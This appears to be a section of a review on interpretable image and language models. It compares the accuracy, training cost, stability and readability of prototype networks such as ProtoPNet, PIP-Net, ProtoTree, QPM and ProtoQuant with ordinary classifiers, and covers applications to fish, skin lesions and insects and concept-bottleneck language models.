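In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller removed most of the differences in backbone and training that make published accuracies hard to compare. They did this by training ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on the same ResNet-50 backbone, searching for good training settings with 50 trials per dataset, and averaging four runs. Besides CUB and Stanford Cars, they used NICO and AwA2. They split NICO, which shows ten kinds of animal, so that the backgrounds differ between training and test photographs. On AwA2, the network has to list an animal's visible attributes, such as stripes.

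| Design | CUB | Cars | NICO | AwA2 | Prototypes active per CUB photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 ± 1.3% | 82.6 ± 1.1% | 90.0 ± 1.3% | 43.9 ± 3.0% | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 ± 0.2% | 83.3 ± 0.6% | 89.9 ± 0.9% | 46.3 ± 6.5% | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 ± 0.6% | 85.8 ± 0.3% | 91.4 ± 0.3% | 62.4 ± 2.7% | 68 |

PIP-Net is the most accurate on all four collections, but all three designs are roughly 5 to 10% less accurate on CUB and Cars than in their original papers. The researchers mainly attribute this to shorter prototype vectors and, for PIP-Net, a coarser grid of latent patches. The explanations were probably harder to interpret, too. PIP-Net had 68 active prototypes for an average bird photograph, compared with ten in Nauta and colleagues' ConvNeXt version, although the two studies count active prototypes slightly differently. A developer who can't reproduce a design's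 original training may therefore get a network that is both less accurate and harder to interpret.

Schlinge and his co-authors did not train an ordinary classifier, so their results rank the prototype designs but don't show how much accuracy any of them loses relative to one. Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, using photographs of 516 insect species. They tuned each prototype network for 36 hours of GPU time and measured balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common species equal weight. ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary classifier with two backbones and less accurate with a third. ProtoTree was about 11 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier.

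ProtoTree lost just as much when Bahng and colleagues used DNA sequences instead of photographs. An ordinary network reached 98.6%, ProtoPNet 98.2% and ProtoTree 87.5%. This fits Moffett and colleagues' evidence that ProtoTree is harder to train. But designers of ProtoPNet took part in both studies, and a group with more experience of prototype trees might find better settings.

Other designs lose less accuracy. One of them, QPM, gives each class exactly five features from a shared set of 50 and adds them up with equal weights. When two species share four features, each has only one that the other lacks, so a reader can quickly see what separates them. For example, the network in *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) distinguishes Brewer's blackbird from the rusty blackbird partly by a feature on the beak. *DINO-QPM* lists QPM on a ResNet-50 as one point less accurate than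 the ordinary network on CUB and 0.4 points less accurate on Cars.

Their own version uses a frozen DINOv2 backbone and scores 88.3% on CUB. A linear probe, a single layer of weighted sums trained on the same frozen backbone, scores 87.9%. Their version also trains a small network on every patch, and the probe has nothing comparable, so these scores don't show that a model can be made readable without losing accuracy.

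Limiting what each piece of evidence can depend on also lowers performance. Tomczyk and colleagues found that IsoPartFormer, which encodes each part separately, scored between 0.7 and 3.2 points lower than the same model with full attention, across birds, cars and aircraft and two backbone sizes.

How much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses depends heavily on the task. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares one such model with four conventionally fine-tuned backbones. The bottleneck model scored 1.3 to 1.5 points lower on ImageNet and 1.5 to 5.9 points lower on the bird dataset CUB. Closely related birds often differ in details that a list of concepts may not cover, which would explain the larger losses.

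| Readable design | Images | Backbone | Comparison network | Readable network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Insects | ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| ProtoPNet | Insects | VGG-16 | 70.1% | 72.4% |
| ProtoPNet | Insects | DenseNet-161 | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| ProtoTree | Insects | ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 67.6% |
| QPM | CUB | ResNet-50 | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| IsoPartFormer | Aircraft | ViT-B | 93.5% | 90.3% |
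| Concept bottleneck | CUB | SigLIP2 | 83.7% | 77.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | ImageNet | SigLIP2 | 87.1% | 85.7% |

### Training effort, speed and repeated runs

Prototype networks often need several training stages, whereas an ordinary classifier usually trains in one stage with one loss. Each loss term added to a prototype network has a weight that somebody must choose. Elhadri and colleagues conclude from the literature that prototype networks can take longer to train than ordinary networks and are less stable in training.

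The effort of tuning also distorts comparisons. *ProtoMask* describes fully tuning every design for every new dataset as too demanding, so it compares the designs under settings known not to be optimal. This favours designs that are easy to train.

Freezing the backbone removes much of the training time, because its output for each training photograph never changes and the program can compute it once and store it. Zimmermann and colleagues' network took six seconds per pass through the training data, while QPM took 40 seconds with a ResNet-50 that was still being trained. The ordinary ResNet-50 also took 40 seconds, so the saving comes from freezing the backbone, not from the readable layers.

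Elhadri and colleagues also report that prototype networks are often slower than ordinary ones at making predictions. ProtoPNet's comparisons between image patches and prototypes are unlikely to be the reason. Comparing 49 patches, each represented by 128 numbers, with 2,000 prototypes takes about 12.5 million subtractions, while a ResNet-50 needs around four billion multiplications for the same photograph.

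Changes to the backbone can add much more computation. Nauta and colleagues' PIP-Net uses a grid of 28 by 28 patches instead of 7 by 7, so its last layers process 16 times as many positions. IsoPartFormer divides an object into up to six parts and also scores every pair of parts. With six parts, each part's patches pass through the last few layers six times instead of once, because the part is scored alone and in five pairs. Drawing the highlighted regions well can also be slow. Schlinge and colleagues tested these regions only on CUB because their drawing method, PRP, needs so much computation.

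Another drawback, which Elhadri and colleagues point out, is that retraining the same design produces different prototypes, because the starting values and the order of the photographs are random. The size of the explanation can also change. Over the four runs on CUB, PIP-Net kept 858 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 77, though each run also used a different part of the training data.

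Despite these differences, each explanation can describe its own network correctly, but an inspection covers only that network. A hospital that had checked every prototype would have to check them all again after retraining. Ordinary networks also change between training runs, but they have no list of reasons to approve.

*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) proposes measuring this variation as the average distance between prototypes from different runs. The distance is meaningful only if the runs share a feature space. Two separately trained backbones could represent the same wing bar with different coordinates, so the prototypes would seem far apart even though they depict the same thing.

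### From bird species to ImageNet

Most prototype networks have been limited to a few hundred similar classes. ImageNet's standard test has 1,000 classes, from daisies to lorries, which share few parts. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reached this scale by freezing the backbone of a trained classifier and replacing only its last step.

Training has two stages. The first learns a codebook, a list of prototype vectors, without class labels by moving each vector towards the latent patches nearest to it. The codebook usually has ten vectors per class, or about 10,000 for ImageNet. The second stage learns how much each prototype counts towards each class. The network computes its scores as PIP-Net does, except that it compares patches with prototype vectors.

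Each cell gives the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, then of ProtoQuant.

| Backbone | CUB | Cars | Dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% → 82.5% | 89.0% → 88.2% | 89.0% → 88.0% | 80.9% → 77.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% → 87.6% | 92.4% → 92.6% | 92.0% → 91.2% | – |
| DeiT-Small | 86.9% → 86.9% | 89.9% → 91.0% | 89.8% → 89.8% | – |
| ConvNeXt-Large | – | – | – | 84.1% → 82.9% |
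| ViT-B/16 | – | – | – | 80.7% → 80.1% |

ProtoQuant loses at most three points of accuracy compared with the ordinary classifier, and sometimes beats it on cars. InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method that also works on ImageNet, lost 13 points with ResNet-50.

However, these accuracies depend on long explanations. When Janusz and colleagues limited each bird species to its ten most important prototypes, accuracy with the ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training brought it back to 86.1%. The version a person could reasonably read is therefore about 2.3 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier, compared with 0.8 points for the full version. Even with only ten prototypes per class, a full explanation of an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes would include 10,000 prototypes.

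The prototypes are also less clear than PIP-Net's. Their average purity on CUB, the share of a prototype's patches that show the same annotated bird part, is 0.47, compared with 0.93 for the original PIP-Net. Some of that gap comes from PIP-Net's finer grid and retrained backbone. With a standard grid and most of its backbone frozen, PIP-Net scored about 0.35.

Janusz and colleagues describe their prototypes as grounded in the training data. This is a weaker guarantee than projection gives, because the first stage moves the prototype vectors towards real patches but never makes them equal to a real patch.

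ProtoQuant resists irrelevant changes to an image well. In Sacha and colleagues' test, which alters the pixels outside a highlighted region, ProtoQuant's accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny fell by 1.7 points, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. Each training pass took about half as long with the backbone frozen as when training the whole network, not counting the work of producing the ordinary classifier that ProtoQuant starts from.

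A larger backbone doesn't always improve accuracy. IsoPartFormer improved from 90.7% to 91.9% on CUB with a larger transformer, but Zimmermann and colleagues' network fell from 88.3% to 86.5% when they moved from the medium to the large version of DINOv2. They suspect the large version's patches contain too little information about the whole photograph. If so, their network's accuracy depends on the same mixing of information between patches that makes highlighted regions unreliable.

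Image size is another limit. Elhadri and colleagues note that most backbones are designed for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 in all, while a mammogram has millions of pixels and a scanned tissue slide can have billions. Shrinking such an image may erase the detail a doctor needs to see.

### Fish, skin lesions and insects

Hatcheries that breed the delta smelt, an endangered Californian fish, need to know each fish's sex, but many existing methods are invasive. Miao and Hung (2026) trained a ProtoTree to identify the sex from photographs in *An interpretable framework using foundation models for fish sex identification*. Their FishProtoNet has three levels, so it contains at most seven prototypes and eight leaves, and a person can see the whole tree at once.

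They first tried an ordinary network, and a post-hoc explanation, a saliency map, showed that it relied on the bottom of the tank. They removed this shortcut by using two general-purpose image models to cut the fish out of each photograph before classifying it.

The table compares FishProtoNet with two ordinary networks at three life stages. The second column shows the accuracy of always choosing the more common sex, calculated from the numbers of photographs.

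| Life stage | Always the same answer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | FishProtoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadult | 58.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% | 54.8% |
| Early spawning | 53.3% | 54.4% | 81.6% | 74.4% |
| After spawning | 52.5% | 81.8% | 85.5% | 81.2% |

For subadults, every network does worse than answering "male" each time. Miao and Hung write that FishProtoNet outperformed ResNet-50 at all three stages, but FishProtoNet was slightly behind after spawning. Its 20-point lead in the early spawning season probably means the ResNet-50 failed to train properly, since FishProtoNet reached 74.4% with the same type of backbone. The vision transformer was clearly better at both later stages, so choosing the readable tree would mean misidentifying more fish.

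The tree can have up to eight leaves for only two classes, so its paths can also contain unnecessary tests. Miao and Hung illustrate a decision path but do not report evaluating whether biologists find it useful.

In medical imaging, the clearest benefit has been finding errors. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net trained to separate benign from malignant skin lesions. Some of its prototypes showed lesions, but one showed coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign cases. The network had learned to treat a coloured patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, which could be dangerous if a malignant lesion had one beside it. A PIP-Net applied to bone fractures learned prototypes that matched a recognised type of ankle fracture.

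An inspector can find a coloured patch in PIP-Net's list without knowing to look for one. But removing the prototype may not solve the problem, as Gautam and colleagues found with their traffic-sign network. Developers therefore have to test the repaired network on photographs with and without the patches.

Bahng and colleagues used a tree's structure to save money on DNA analysis. Each node in their combined tree tests either a photograph or a DNA sequence, so an insect whose path contains only photograph tests needs no DNA analysis. The tree skipped DNA analysis for 76% of insects and had a balanced accuracy of 82.6%. A pair of ProtoPNets, one for each kind of data, skipped it for only 40% but had a balanced accuracy of 97.3%.

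### Why research on prototypes may have slowed

Elhadri and colleagues started from 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept 53 from leading journals and conferences. Of these, 45 present methods, three are analyses and five are surveys. Images are the subject of 42 papers, and only 11 cover other kinds of data: four on sequences, two on text, and one each on graphs, sound, video, images with language, and other combinations of data.

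The number of papers rose until 2023 and fell in 2024 and 2025. Elhadri and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the drop. Their search misses papers that don't cite ProtoPNet, and the database sometimes records the wrong journal or conference. Four of the five surveys appeared in 2023, which inflates that year's total. Researchers may also be publishing less because the open problems are difficult and they lack a clear direction.

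Only the last of these would mean that the field has slowed. The count also excludes workshop papers, so it is weak evidence of a wider loss of interest. However, researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate prototype explanations. Many think the best test is with experts doing their actual work, but such tests are rare because they are expensive. None of the 53 papers addresses the problems that Elhadri and colleagues group under safety and practical use.

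Using prototypes for text raises a more basic problem, because it is unclear what part of a sentence would correspond to a beak or a wing in a photograph. It could be a word, a phrase or the whole sentence, and the same words can mean different things in different contexts.

### Language models with readable concepts

Interpretable language models have mostly avoided this problem by using named concepts instead of prototypes. Among the image networks, they most resemble the concept bottleneck. Unlike prototype trees, they have no pictured examples to compare with and no branching path.

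A language model generates text by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a 2026 study of how such models scale, Madsen and colleagues placed a concept module between the model's last internal vector and the layer that scores the possible tokens. They trained standard and readable versions at several sizes for two kinds of model, one that generates a single token at a time and one that generates text in blocks.

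The module's size relative to the rest of the model shrinks quickly as the model grows. For a fixed list of concepts, its number of weights grows in proportion to d, the length of the internal vectors, while the rest of the model grows in proportion to d² × L, where L is the number of layers. If both d and L double, the module doubles but the rest becomes eight times larger, so the module's relative size falls to a quarter of what it was. The module was larger than the rest of the network in the smallest models, but it should be a small fraction of the eight-billion-parameter model. Even a small module can restrict what the model expresses, so its size doesn't determine how much prediction quality is lost.

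*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares four readable designs on a tiny language model with four layers, a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and 623 concepts.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Increase over the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 4.21 | – |
| CBM (concept bottleneck) | 4.92 | 17% |
| ICRM | 6.02 | 43% |
| Steerling | 6.07 | 44% |
| CRM | 9.78 | 132% |

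The designs differ partly in how they treat the residual, the information in the internal vector that the named concepts don't capture. Discarding it makes the explanation complete but can hurt predictions, because no list of 623 concepts covers everything a writer might need. Passing it to the output creates the same kind of bypass as the backbone term in ViT-NeT's leaves.

In all these models, a person can see which concepts contributed to a token, but not how the earlier layers detected them. Concept scores can also leak information, as they do in image models. Each explanation covers a single token, so a 300-token answer comes with 300 explanations, none of which describes the answer's overall argument.
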